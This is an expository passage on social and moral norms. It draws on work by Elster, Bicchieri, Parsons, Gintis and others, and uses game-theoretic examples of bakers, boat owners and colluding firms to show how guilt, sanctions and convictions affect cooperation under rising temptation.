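The social theorist Jon Elster divided norms differently. In *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989), he separated social norms from moral norms and from legal norms, which specialists enforce because they would otherwise lose their jobs. In *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms* (2005), he added *quasi-moral norms*, which people follow when they can see others following them. A social norm, in Elster's narrower sense, affects people when others can see what they do.

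Suppose a boat owner is out on a dark night with his lights off. He can see that all the other boats are in the harbour, but nobody can see him. If he has a moral norm against fishing in the bay, he stays out of it, as he would on any night. If he has a quasi-moral norm, he stays out because the others have, and would go in if he saw their lights there. If he follows only a social norm, he goes in. The next day, a crowd on the quay can see his boat, but he doesn't know where theirs have been. The social norm now keeps him out of the bay, but the quasi-moral norm gives him no reason to stay out.

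Bicchieri's social norms fall on both sides of Elster's distinction. People who find others' expectations reasonable can follow a norm unobserved, as long as they think others follow it too, so they are close to Elster's quasi-moral case. People who conform out of fear or a wish to please do so only when they think others can observe them.

A 2010 experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe, shows how much an audience can matter. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers could split $10 equally, take $8 and leave $2, or let a coin flip decide between those two divisions. Most participants believed that a majority considered both the equal split and the coin flip fair.

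When responders knew about the coin and could tell whether the proposer had used it, proposers chose it more often than in the other conditions. When responders didn't know the coin existed, proposers chose the equal split much more often than the coin. When responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether an $8–$2 division came from the coin or from the proposer, the most common choice was to take the $8. The proposers had the same idea of fairness in all three conditions, but many stopped acting on it when they could pass off a selfish choice as bad luck.

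### Who punishes the people who don't punish?

Sanctions can restrain people as guilt does. If other fishermen shun an owner who enters the bay, and this lowers his payoff by 3, his temptation falls from 5 to 2, just as it did when guilt lowered his payoff by the same amount. Most such sanctions are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism.

A sanction alone doesn't make a rule a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ban on naked sunbathing on public beaches. A bather who obeys only to avoid the penalty would do so whatever other people did, whereas someone who follows a social norm also cares whether others follow it. Sanctions also can't explain why people conform when nobody could catch them. They work best in small groups whose members meet repeatedly, know one another and can see what each one does. People also have to recognise a sanction as a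 sanction, and Alice could not tell that Bob's refusal to help Carole was one.

Punishing also hurts the punisher. A fisherman who shuns the offender loses a customer or a friend, while everyone who fishes there benefits from the deterrent. Each would rather leave the shunning to the others, and if all of them do, the offender has nothing to fear. This repeats the original dilemma, with punishing in place of staying out of the bay, and economists call it the *second-order* problem.

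In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that groups get people to punish norm violators through *meta-norms*, which tell people to punish those who fail to punish. The economist George Akerlof had described something similar in 1980. In his model, a social norm forbids employers to hire people at reduced wages, and existing workers refuse to train newcomers who undercut them. A worker who trained one would lose their reputation among colleagues for taking part in the breach.

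The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a meta-norm only moves the problem up a level, since somebody has to punish the people who fail to enforce it. The objection is sound if everyone punishes only under threat, but some people may punish out of anger. Elster sees experiments by the economist Ernst Fehr and colleagues as conclusive evidence that people have motives beyond self-interest, and as showing that punishment could overcome this second-order problem. Some sanctions are also very easy to impose, such as refusing to greet a man in the harbour, which may hurt him a good deal if everyone there does it.

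In a 2013 experiment by Reuben and Riedl, groups whose members could not punish one another drifted towards contributing nothing to a shared pot. When members could punish, a significant number of groups came to follow the rule that everyone should contribute as much as possible, and others settled on contributions that were fair relative to one another. But punishment may not be people's first response to a breach. Bicchieri and Sontuoso report that Chavez and Bicchieri, also in 2013, found that outside observers of an ultimatum game tended to compensate the victims of unfair divisions instead of punishing the offenders, though they were willing to punish when they could not compensate.

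### When conduct and approval conflict

What people do usually matches what they approve of, so it is hard to tell which of the two keeps a norm in place. Where corruption is widespread, the two conflict, because most people condemn bribes but many still pay them. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) created such a conflict in the laboratory with the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result.

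Before choosing, one group of dictators heard that most participants in an earlier session had been generous, and another heard that most had been selfish. A third group heard instead that most earlier participants thought people should be generous, and a fourth that most thought people should be selfish. Other groups heard both what most had done and what most thought people should do, and in some of these groups the two conflicted.

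When the messages did not conflict, information about others' conduct and about their approval both influenced what dictators expected and what they gave. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the message about conduct affected their choices. After Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for what dictators expected others to do, dictators' beliefs about what others approved of had no significant further effect.

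Approval can affect behavior even when people don't know how others behave. In a 2015 experiment, Schram and Charness told dictators only what a group of uninvolved people thought they ought to do, and this changed how much they gave. A reasonable reading of the two experiments is that people follow what others approve of until they learn that others ignore it. If so, a campaign that reminds people bribery is wrong could fail, or even backfire, by also mentioning how common it is.

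Bicchieri and Xiao's result may understate the effect of disapproval outside the laboratory. The recipient in a dictator game cannot respond, so the dictator does not have to worry about being shunned. A baker who opens on a Sunday risks losing disapproving customers to other bakeries.

### Disputes about where social norms begin and end

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argued in 2013 that accountability is the defining feature of norms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, norms, unlike shared habits and desires, put people in a position to praise and blame one another for what they do. This accountability may or may not lead people to coordinate their behaviour.

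When a norm is failing, the accountability view and Bicchieri's conditional-preference account can differ on whether it still exists. Suppose most of the harbour now fishes in the bay, but every owner who does so still feels he has to explain himself, and the others still think they may demand an explanation. On the accountability view, the norm exists as long as this continues. Bicchieri's definition also allows a norm to exist when few people follow it, but only if enough of them would return to it once they expected others to. Her account is more useful for predicting how many boats will enter the bay next week, because it specifies the beliefs on which each owner's choice depends. The accountability view draws attention to something that a count of boats would miss. Owners who still blame one another have a basis for restoring the old restraint that a shared habit alone would not have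 given them.

Scholars also dispute where social norms end and conventions begin. *The Rules We Live By* says that a social norm never solves a problem that started as a coordination game, because following the norm has to go against people's narrower interests. *Social Norms of Coordination and Cooperation* (2018) rejects this sharp line between norms and conventions. Some of Bicchieri's own examples support the objection. In the stag hunt, hunting together is a convention, but one hunter who goes off to chase a hare may leave the others without dinner, so they may start to punish deserters. Bicchieri accepts that the convention can then become a full social norm, and expects the same wherever breaking a convention harms other people.

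The bakers' habit of closing on Sundays fits that description, because a baker who opens alone reduces the other's payoff by 4. At first they may close only because each expects the other to, but after some years each may also feel entitled to the other's restraint. The convention would remain, and the norm would give each baker a second reason to close.

The distinction between social and moral norms is also disputed. *Are moral norms distinct from social norms?* argues that Bicchieri's and Elster's classifications should both be abandoned because they miss the causally important features of norms, although both draw attention to neglected parts of the psychology of compliance. Bicchieri concedes that even a commitment to the sanctity of life can give way in a community where murder happens daily and most people condone it. Someone there might at first resist violence, then react to it,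 and finally commit it, as guilt gradually turns into complacency. Such a person's restraint would depend on other people, though a few violations would not be enough to show it.

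## How moral conviction enters a person's choices

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, writing from the 1930s on, gave an influential account of where guilt over breaking moral norms comes from. He asked what keeps people who pursue their own ends from living in a permanent war of all against all, and answered that they grow up sharing the same values. Parents and others close to a child teach these values until they become part of the child's personality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that adults brought up this way still act on their preferences, but their upbringing has shaped those preferences. Just thinking about breaking a norm makes them feel guilt or shame, so nobody has to threaten them into following it.

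If Parsons was right about norms in general, norms should change slowly, and only through intensive contact between people. It should also follow that people's behaviour changes when their beliefs about right conduct change, and that people who have internalized a norm do not care whether others are likely to keep it.

The evidence from social psychology fits these predictions poorly. Strangers can develop new norms quickly, and people who marry or join a university faculty pick up the norms of their new role fairly easily. In 1934, Richard LaPiere reported that the Americans he observed behaved tolerantly towards Chinese people, although anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread. In 1969, Warner and DeFleur found that discrimination depended mainly on what people believed society wanted them to do, and less on what they thought they should do.

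These findings are weaker evidence against the influence of moral conviction than they seem. Much of the research measured attitudes, which are general feelings for or against something, and a hotel clerk can dislike a group of people without believing that he ought to turn them away. Many studies also did not separate what people think is right from what they think others consider right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Parsons's theory might explain moral norms, though it fails as a general theory of social norms.

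### Do people act on what they think is right?

A fairer test is to ask people about the same acts they will later choose between. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, did this with four games. Participants first went online and rated every possible action in each game from very inappropriate to very appropriate, once according to society's opinion and once according to their own. About four weeks later, they played the games for money in a laboratory, which nobody had told them they would do. They divided money with people who had to accept the result, and in one game a 40% tax applied to whatever they gave. They could also reject a stingy offer and pay to punish somebody who had treated a third person unfairly.

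Bašić and Verrina describe the value of an action to a person as

U = V(m) + αS + βP.

V(m) is the value of the money an action brings. S is how appropriate the person thinks society finds the action, and P is how appropriate the person finds it, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The weights α and β measure how much the person cares about each. Money, S and P each helped to predict choices in all four games. P would have added nothing to a prediction that already used S if people's convictions only echoed what they took to be society's view.

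Some participants knew they would have to stand up at the end, give their first name and read out all their choices. They put more weight on social norms than other participants did, both in two of the games and across all four together, and about the same weight on personal norms. The audience seems to have increased the influence of society's opinion without reducing that of people's own.

Participants do not seem to have simply called "appropriate" whatever they wanted to do. If they had, their ratings would already have reflected their interest in money and in society's approval, and neither should have improved the predictions further, but both did. The result also held among participants who remembered their ratings imperfectly, and in a version where the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice. A bigger limitation is that Bašić and Verrina could not assign people their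 convictions, so some other trait might explain both the ratings and the choices.

Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review experiments that come closer to showing cause and effect. When researchers asked people to say what they personally thought was morally right before dividing some money, people gave considerably more, and the effect lasted into a prisoner's dilemma they played afterwards. Capraro and Perc also note that in Schram and Charness's experiment, hearing what uninvolved people thought they ought to give made dictators more generous only when their choices were public.

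In other experiments, people could tell a lie that would benefit both themselves and the person they lied to. Many told the truth anyway. Bicchieri's formula can't explain their honesty, because the lie would have harmed nobody.

### Guilt, constraints and rankings

In Bašić and Verrina's equation, a conviction is one more thing a person weighs. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount of guilt, g, from the payoff of breaking the rule. Unlike guilt over breaking a social norm, g is the same whether or not others keep the rule. Suppose a boat owner feels guilt of 3 about fishing in the bay. His payoffs for a single season, with and without a norm, are as follows.

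| | Other stays out | Other fishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 3 | 0 |
| **Fish, with no norm** | 5 | 1 |
| **Fish, with a social norm** | 2 | 1 |
| **Fish, with a conviction** | 2 | −2 |

An owner who follows only the social norm still fishes if he expects the other owner to, but an owner with the moral conviction does best to stay out whether or not the other fishes.

Guilt of this kind also lowers a baker's required confidence that her rival will close, from 2/3 to (2 − g)/3. If g is 1, she needs to think the chance is at least one in three. If g is 2 or more, she closes even when she is certain that he will open. But when enough festival visitors come to town, the takings exceed her guilt and she opens.

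Guilt may also depend on how far a person strays from what they think is right. *Modelling social norms* sets out a version by the evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets in which guilt grows with the square of that distance. Suppose a baker thinks she should not open at all on Sundays. Each hour of trade is worth 1 to her, and opening for h hours causes her h²/4 of guilt, measured in the same units. She does best to open for two hours, which bring in 2 and cause 1 of guilt. If an hour's trade were worth 2, she would open for four. This version therefore predicts that people will partly breach their own standards, and will stray further as the temptation grows.

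In Gavrilets's model, people's beliefs also shift towards what they have done. If the baker's idea of the right opening hours moves a fifth of the way towards her actual hours each week, then after the first Sunday she thinks 0.4 hours would be fine. With trade worth 1 an hour, she opens for 2.4 hours the next week and 2.8 the week after. Her conviction weakens even though her circumstances haven't changed.

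But guilt seems an incomplete account of conviction. Suppose the baker could take a cheap and harmless pill that prevented her from feeling guilty. If guilt were her only reason for staying closed, she would do best to take the pill and open. Many people with a conviction would refuse it, because they think the act is wrong and not just unpleasant to have done. In 1977, the economist Amartya Sen drew a similar distinction between sympathy and commitment. People act from sympathy if they try to stop torture because the thought of it makes them ill, and from commitment if they would feel no worse if it went on but try to stop it because they think it is wrong. Sen argued that because of commitment, what people choose can differ from what makes them better off, and he later suggested that commitment can work as a constraint people impose on their own choices.

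A person with such a constraint rules out the forbidden acts and then picks the best of what is left. If opening on Sunday is forbidden, the baker chooses between a walk and a nap, however large the festival is. The temptation may still affect how she interprets the rule. She might leave loaves outside in a box with a slot for coins, and the more visitors there are, the more she stands to gain by deciding that this does not count as opening.

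Constraints fit the way philosophers usually describe moral people. Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, distinguishes complying with a norm from conforming to it. A trader conforms if he is honest to protect his reputation and complies if he is honest because he ought to be. Verbeek adds that compliance is hard to square with the usual idea of rationality. If the trader has other good reasons to be honest, the norm seems irrelevant, and if he has none, it is unclear why the norm alone should make honesty rational. Elizabeth Anderson sees this as a problem for the usual idea of rationality, arguing in *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000) that the assumption that people maximize expected utility does little to explain what they do.

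A person can also treat a conviction as a rule that always comes first, ranking acts by whether they break it and considering payoffs only to break ties. To express this as guilt, g would have to be larger than any possible gain.

Rankings and constraints both make a conviction absolute, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose telling one lie today would save somebody from having to tell two next week. A person who ranks minimizing lies above everything else would tell it, but a person with a constraint against lying would not.

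| | If the gain grows | If every option breaks the rule | If an act only risks breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilt as a cost** | Breaks the rule once the gain exceeds the guilt | Weighs payoffs against guilt as usual | Counts the guilt in proportion to the risk |
| **Constraint** | Keeps the rule | Has no permitted option left | Depends on whether the rule covers risks |
| **Ranking** | Keeps the rule | Chooses the least serious breach | Avoids even a tiny risk at any cost |

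The last column gives reason to doubt that many people follow a strict ranking. Someone who put avoiding any risk of killing a person above every other good could never drive to the shops. Most people who say that life is beyond price do drive, so they must either have a constraint that covers only some ways of causing death or weigh small risks against other goods.

When temptations are small, all three models predict restraint. Someone whose guilt is worth 1,000 will refuse every bribe below 1,000, just as someone with an absolute conviction would.

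### Why anyone would come to hold a costly conviction

People whose moral convictions hold them back while others profit should do worse than their rivals, so it is not obvious why such convictions persist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (Gintis, 2003) develops an explanation that the economist Herbert Simon had suggested. Many norms, such as cleanliness, hard work and planning ahead, benefit the person who holds them. Because human circumstances changed faster than genes could adapt, people whose wants teaching could change did better than people whose wants were fixed. Altruistic norms "hitchhike" on this ability because people absorb them along with the norms that benefit the holder and have trouble telling the two apart. For example, people often believe that immoral acts lead to disease, just as poor hygiene does.

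In Gintis's model, people who hold an altruistic norm lose a proportion of their reproductive success. People who do not learn the norm at home may still learn it from the rest of society. The norm can last if the proportion of these people who would learn it if everyone else held it is greater than the proportion of reproductive success lost. Otherwise, it can die out even though none of its holders ever gives it up, because they have fewer children to pass it on to.

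Gintis then allowed people to copy others who were doing better. The norm now lasts only if

copying < (teaching − cost) / (1 − teaching),

where copying measures how readily people switch. If teaching is 0.3 and cost is 0.05, the norm can withstand copying of up to about 0.36. If the cost rises to 0.2, the limit falls to about 0.14. Gintis expects copying to be weak unless a norm is very costly. In his simulations of 256 groups, the share of people with an altruistic norm rose from 10% to more than 85%. But he thinks that some norms ask too much, such as giving according to one's ability and taking according to one's needs, because those who break them gain too much.

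Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, modelled people who could join in collective work and punish those who didn't. At first, nobody in the model cared about norms for their own sake, but the ability to do so could evolve. A later model that builds on this work, in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, uses η for a person's ability to internalize a norm and v for the value the norm gives to cooperating. A person with material payoff m then gets

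(1 − η)m + ηv

for cooperating, and (1 − η)m for not cooperating. They cooperate as long as the material gain from refusing is less than ηv/(1 − η), which is the price of their conviction. If v is 2, the price is 2 when η is 0.5 and 18 when η is 0.9. When η is 1, no gain is large enough.

Gavrilets and Richerson found that intermediate levels of internalization were usually the most common, so most people in their simulations would abandon their convictions if the sacrifice were large enough. The simulations sometimes also produced a few "oversocialized" people, who would follow norms however great the sacrifice, and a few "undersocialized" people, who were unaffected by norms. Internalization evolved much more easily when groups encouraged members to punish free riders. Encouraging them only to take part in the work was not effective.

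In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) doubt the suggestion in Gintis's account that people adopt norms that harm them by mistake. They argue that the harm from going to war, for instance, is obvious. They simulated groups in which internalizing a norm brought no separate benefit and about half of all actions went unseen. Anyone caught not cooperating lost their share of what the group produced. The simulations began with 2% internalizers. These internalizers became more willing to cooperate unseen when most of their group cooperated, and less willing when most did not.

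Internalizers always remained a minority, but they had a large effect at intermediate ratios of benefit to cost. In most of these cases, they at least doubled the amount of cooperation beyond what random errors would produce, and most of the increase came from other people. The effect was largest when internalizers made up about 10% of the population. Their cooperation helped make punishment more effective. Suppose cooperating costs 1, and a selfish person who refuses has a 40% chance of being seen and losing their share of the group's output. If the share is worth 2, they lose 0.8 on average by refusing, so they refuse. If more cooperation raises the share to 3, they would lose 1.2 on average, so they cooperate.

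Internalizers also pushed groups towards either very high or very low cooperation. This may have strengthened selection between groups, because cooperative groups do better in competition. However, internalizers copy the majority, so they would internalize selfishness just as readily as cooperation. They therefore do not follow a moral norm as this report defines it.

A conviction may also benefit the person who holds it by attracting partners. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that people who depend on sharing food have good reason to prefer companions who find sharing rewarding in itself. Such motives are hard to see, so people need costly signals to show that theirs are genuine. A boat owner who turns down a good catch might lose money that night but gain a business partner who trusts him for years.

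Groups can also produce convictions deliberately. Dutta (2021), in *The whip and the Bible*, treats internalization as a group's investment in changing its members' preferences, and asks when the group would do better to rely on incentives. A fine may be cheaper than years of moral instruction if every fisherman has to pass the harbour on the way home, but it is of little use if each fishes alone at night.

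### Rigid rules and plausible excuses

A sign at an Oxford college once read "Please keep off the grass—unless you have a good reason." Most rules don't include such an exception. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) explain this without assuming that anyone holds a moral conviction. If two roommates agree to clean whenever they are not too busy, and one doesn't clean, the other can't tell whether that roommate is overworked or lazy. With a fixed rota, anyone who fails to clean on their day has clearly broken the rule.

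In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Contributing usually costs γ, which is less than the benefit to others, but when a person is ill or overworked, it costs more than that benefit. Others can see who contributed but not always why somebody didn't. A person who shirks without a good reason still appears to have one with probability ε.

Afterwards, each person meets a series of new partners, who know their record and decide whether to trust them. Being trusted is worth b. A trusted person can repay the partner at a cost of c, or keep everything and lose the trust of later partners. People differ in patience, measured by their discount factor, δ.

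The model has two cooperative equilibria. Under the *flexible* norm, partners trust people who contributed and people who seem to have had a good reason not to. Shirking without a reason saves γ now. With probability 1 − ε, it also costs the shirker the next partner's trust, which is worth δb today. A person therefore contributes in normal circumstances if

δ ≥ γ / ((1 − ε)b).

Under the *rigid* norm, partners trust only those who contributed. An excuse no longer helps, so a person contributes if

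δ ≥ γ / b.

When γ = 0.5, b = 2 and ε = 0.4, the threshold is about 0.42 under the flexible norm and 0.25 under the rigid one. People whose patience falls between these values are opportunists, who contribute only if excuses don't work.

Either norm can last only if partners are right to trust the people they are supposed to trust under it. Suppose there are 1,000 people with patience spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 200 of them have a real hardship. A partner gives up 1 to trust someone and receives 2 if that person repays, so trusting is worthwhile only if at least half of those trusted repay. If repaying also means giving up 1, only people with a patience of at least 0.5 will repay.

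Under the flexible norm, none of the 200 people with a hardship contributes. About 333 of the other 800 shirk, and 133 of these pass as having a hardship. Together with the 200 who really have one, 333 people have a plausible excuse, but only 100 of them, or 30%, would repay a partner. Partners therefore do better to stop accepting excuses, and the flexible norm collapses. Under the rigid norm, about 667 people contribute and 467 of them, or 70%, would repay, so the norm can last.

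But under the rigid norm, about 67 people contribute despite a real hardship. With the numbers that Lie-Panis and colleagues use, each loses 2 to give the others only 0.75. Another 33 or so have a good reason not to contribute and lose their first partner's trust, even though they would have repaid it. Lie-Panis and colleagues call this a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. They predict flexible rules among friends and family, and rigid ones among strangers or where hardship is easy to fake. For example, people are more likely to give up a seat for a woman in late pregnancy than for one in early pregnancy, who may need it just as much but is less visibly pregnant.

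The model is theoretical, and the examples illustrate it without testing it. But it shows that a rule can allow no excuses even when nobody follows it out of conviction. Everyone in the model contributes only if doing so benefits them. If the cost of contributing rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the minimum patience needed to contribute under the rigid norm would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, and people with a patience between those values would stop. A person may feel that they would never break a rule when they actually follow it because they benefit from other people's trust. One way to find out would be to see what they do where nobody will ever learn their record.

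### Whether conventions or convictions come first

The political theorist Russell Hardin believed that social order develops mainly from conventions that serve people's own interests. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that it depends on internalized moral rules, even in small groups whose members all know one another. According to Gaus, Hardin thought that theories based on moral commitment had to rely on something weak and rather mysterious. Hardin used the word "magical" for the sense of justice that John Rawls added to his theory to make justice work on a large scale.

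Gaus replies that self-interested reciprocity breaks down too easily. In simulations by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, in which people occasionally made mistakes, cooperation seldom evolved in groups of more than 10 and almost never in groups of more than 15. He also cites experiments with a game in which one player takes some of another's money, and the victim can destroy part of it before the taker gets it. Punishment led takers to take less in the next round only if they thought they had been unfair. If punishment worked only by making it costly to take money, it should have affected all takers in the same way.

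Hardin's view is more persuasive for large societies. He suggested that moral rules cover particular kinds of acts, so they can't keep up when people constantly find new things to do. Laws and courts can also replace some of the restraint that moral rules provide in a small group. The games that Gaus cites provide little evidence about whether guilt would have the same effect among millions of strangers.

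Neither self-interest nor moral conviction has to come first in every case. Self-interest is enough to keep the two bakers closed on Sundays, but it cannot explain why a police officer would refuse a bribe that nobody else will know about. Gaus adds that moral rules can help even where self-interest is enough, because people sometimes make mistakes. If one baker opens on a Sunday by accident, her rival is less likely to give up on the arrangement when he believes that closing is right.

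Even if Gaus is right, the rules he has in mind may not survive when others break them. He counts a rule as part of a person's social morality only if their own convictions support it and they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to follow it too. Someone could still believe in a rule after everyone else had abandoned it, but it would no longer meet Gaus's definition.

### What a judgment rests on

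Nicholas Southwood proposes separating moral judgments from conventional ones by whether they rest, at least partly, on an existing practice. A guest who thinks he ought to take off his shoes because people do so in this house is making a conventional judgment. If he thinks he ought not to steal from his hosts, and would think so whatever people did there, he is making a moral one. The strength of his feelings does not determine which kind of judgment he is making, since he might be more embarrassed about his shoes than about stealing a teaspoon.

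Some judgments combine the two. A driver thinks she must keep right both because everyone else does and because driving on the left would endanger people. The practice determines which side is dangerous, but the principle that she should not endanger people does not depend on it. Property rules can work the same way. Two countries may have different rules about who owns fish in a shared river, and people in both may still think it wrong to take what belongs to someone else. Verbeek separates the question of why an individual should comply with a norm from the question of whether the norm is justified.

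The test concerns people's reasons, so we cannot predict their behaviour from it alone. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri notes that a person may keep Jewish dietary laws whether or not other Jews do. Neither that person's judgment nor their behaviour depends on what others do. A boat owner, however, may believe that fishing in the bay is wrong whatever other owners do, and still fish there once they have started, because he cannot afford to be the only one who comes home without a catch.

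## What a change in payoffs does to each kind of restraint

Suppose the July festival in the bakers' town becomes weekly, which raises the temptation, c, the amount a baker earns by opening alone on a Sunday. Each baker still gets 4 if both close, 2 if both open, and 0 for closing while the other opens.

The effect depends on what was keeping the bakers closed. If it was a convention, the formula for required confidence applies unchanged. If a baker also follows a social norm with a sensitivity k of 0.25, guilt lowers her payoff by 1 when she opens while her rival is closed. If she has a conviction, she feels guilty about opening whether or not her rival opens. The table shows how confident she must be that he will close for closing to remain her best choice.

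| Temptation (c) | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Convention** | 0.67 | 0.80 | none | none |
| **Social norm (k = 0.25)** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.80 | none |
| **Conviction (guilt of 1)** | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 | none |
| **Conviction (guilt of 2)** | any belief | any belief | any belief | any belief |

"None" means that a baker does best to open even if she is certain that her rival will close, so restraint is no longer an equilibrium. The social-norm row includes only guilt. A baker who would also resent being let down needs more confidence (0.60, 0.67 and 0.86 at the first three temptations).

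The convention is in danger even before the temptation passes 4, the point above which a baker would open even if she were certain her rival would close. If a baker is only 75% sure that her rival will close, a temptation of 3 gives her an average of 3 by closing and 2.75 by opening, so she closes. When the temptation is 3.5, she still averages 3 by closing but 3.125 by opening, so she opens, although she would still rather have both shops closed.

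The temptation doesn't have to rise for both bakers. Suppose one baker's temptation is still 3, but she thinks there is a 40% chance that a large hotel order will make her rival open whatever she does. She can then be at most 60% sure that he will close, so she opens.

Guilt of 1 raises the breaking point from 4 to 5, whether it comes from the social norm or from the conviction. Below that point, a baker with the conviction needs less confidence that her rival will stay closed, because she would feel guilty about opening even if the rival opened too. Guilt of 2 already kept a baker closed whatever she expected of her rival, and it continues to do so until the temptation passes 6.

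A conviction that can be outweighed therefore raises the breaking point but doesn't remove it, and if the temptation keeps growing, a much stronger conviction may delay the break by fairly little. Suppose the temptation starts at 3 and grows by 10% a year. It passes 4, the breaking point without guilt, after about three years, and 6, the breaking point with guilt worth 2, after a little over seven. A baker whose guilt was worth 10, five times as much, would hold out for about 16 years.

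A baker whose guilt keeps her from giving in to temptation may still open if she fears closing alone. Suppose the temptation stays at 3, but a baker who closes alone now risks losing the shop, so that b falls from 0 to −2. Under the convention, the required confidence rises to 0.80, just as it did when the temptation rose to 3.5. The baker with guilt of 2, who previously closed whatever she expected her rival to do, now closes only if she thinks her rival is at least 40% likely to close too.

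### When the gain grows in repeated play

The two boat owners stayed out of the bay because each expected the other to retaliate. Mutual restraint brought them 3 each season (R), mutual fishing 1 (P), and fishing alone 5 (T), so they needed a discount factor of at least 0.5. If a new buyer pays more for fish from the bay and T rises to 9, the minimum becomes

(9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75.

An owner now gains 6 at once from a breach but still loses only 2 in each later season. An owner with a discount factor of 0.6 would have stayed out before and now goes in. More patient owners would also go in, but only for a larger temptation. With a discount factor of 0.9, they stay out for any temptation up to 21.

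As with the bakers, a rising T makes restraint require more trust before it makes restraint impossible. Suppose an owner with a discount factor of 0.8 is choosing between the conditional rule and always fishing. To choose the rule when T is 5, he needs to think there is at least a one-in-seven chance that the other owner will follow it. When T is 9, he needs to think the chance is at least one in three.

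Restraint also weakens if the owners may not meet again. Let q be the chance each season that the contest ends for good, perhaps because the fish disappear. Next season's payoff counts only if the contest continues, so the discount factor becomes δ(1 − q). With δ at 0.9, restraint survives a q of up to about 44% when T is 5, but only about 17% when T is 9. Raising T from 5 to 9 and q from zero to 20% therefore ends restraint, though neither change would do so alone. With q at 20%, the effective discount factor is 0.72, which is enough when T is 5 but not when T is 9.

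The same arithmetic applies if a breach might drive the other owner out of business. Suppose that an owner who breaks the rule has a chance q of doing this and then collecting T every season, and that otherwise both fish from then on. Restraint again requires δ(1 − q) to be at least (T − R)/(T − P). An owner with a δ of 0.9 and a T of 9 would break the rule if his chance of driving the other out were slightly more than one in six.

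### Why a boom can be worse than lasting prosperity

If all the owners' payoffs doubled permanently, the gain from a breach and the later losses would both double, so the minimum discount factor would still be 0.5. A single season of doubled payoffs is more dangerous, because an owner could gain 4 by fishing but would still lose only 2 in each later season. If his discount factor is 0.6, those losses are worth 3 to him today. He therefore stays out in an ordinary season, when a breach would gain him 2, but fishes during the boom.

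Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, applied this reasoning to firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. Suppose three such firms each earn 10 in a normal year. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns 30, a gain of 20. If the price war that follows would cost it 30 in today's terms, it does not undercut. In a rare year when demand doubles, each firm could earn 20 at the high price, so undercutting would gain it 40, more than the price war would cost. But the firms can keep the arrangement going by lowering their price until each earns 15, because undercutting then gains only 30.

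Partial cooperation can therefore survive a boom, but the firms have to agree, without talking, on how far to lower their price. In the working paper that preceded the article, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and the competitive price. These firms stop cooperating altogether when demand is high. Each firm then expects less profit from future cooperation and has less to lose by cheating, so cooperation fails at some levels of demand that it would otherwise have survived. People who follow a yes-or-no rule likewise have no partial form of cooperation to fall back on when temptation is briefly too great.

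The result depends on the boom being temporary. In the model, demand this year doesn't predict demand next year, so the expected cost of a price war is the same in good and bad years. If a boom made later booms more likely, firms would have more to lose by starting a price war during one.

Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their model in the American railroads of the 1880s and the car industry of the 1950s, where price wars occurred when demand was high, and in cement prices, which tended to fall in booms. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later study of American manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, though prices in high-margin industries did move against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the model predicts.

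### When conviction undermines the threat to retaliate

A conviction sometimes makes the retaliation less believable, so an owner with both a conviction and a fear of retaliation is not always safer than an owner with only one of them.

When the temptation was 5, guilt of 3 was enough to keep an owner out of the bay whatever the other did, but it isn't enough when the temptation is 9. Suppose both owners feel guilt of 3 whenever they fish there, even in retaliation. Each owner's payoffs for a season are then as follows.

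| | Other stays out | Other fishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 3 | 0 |
| **Fish** | 6 | −2 |

With these payoffs, the formula gives a minimum discount factor of (6 − 3)/(6 + 2), or 0.375, half of what the owners needed without guilt. But the formula assumes that the injured owner will carry out his threat to fish. He would get −2 by fishing and 0 by staying out, so he does better to keep staying out after a breach. An owner who knows this can take 6 every season while the other gets nothing.

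In the classification used in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010), guilt has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a *snowdrift game*, also known as chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Confidence that the other owner will stay out now gives an owner a reason to go in. He stays out if he thinks the chance of the other staying out is less than 40%, and goes in if he thinks it is higher. In a large population whose members copy whoever does better, about 40% would end up staying out, and the other 60% would go in and benefit from their restraint.

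With a temptation of 9, this problem affects every level of guilt between 1 and 6, where owners feel too guilty to retaliate but not guilty enough to resist fishing. Below 1, an injured owner would still retaliate, and guilt helps by lowering the minimum discount factor from 0.75 towards 0.625. Above 6, nobody wants to fish.

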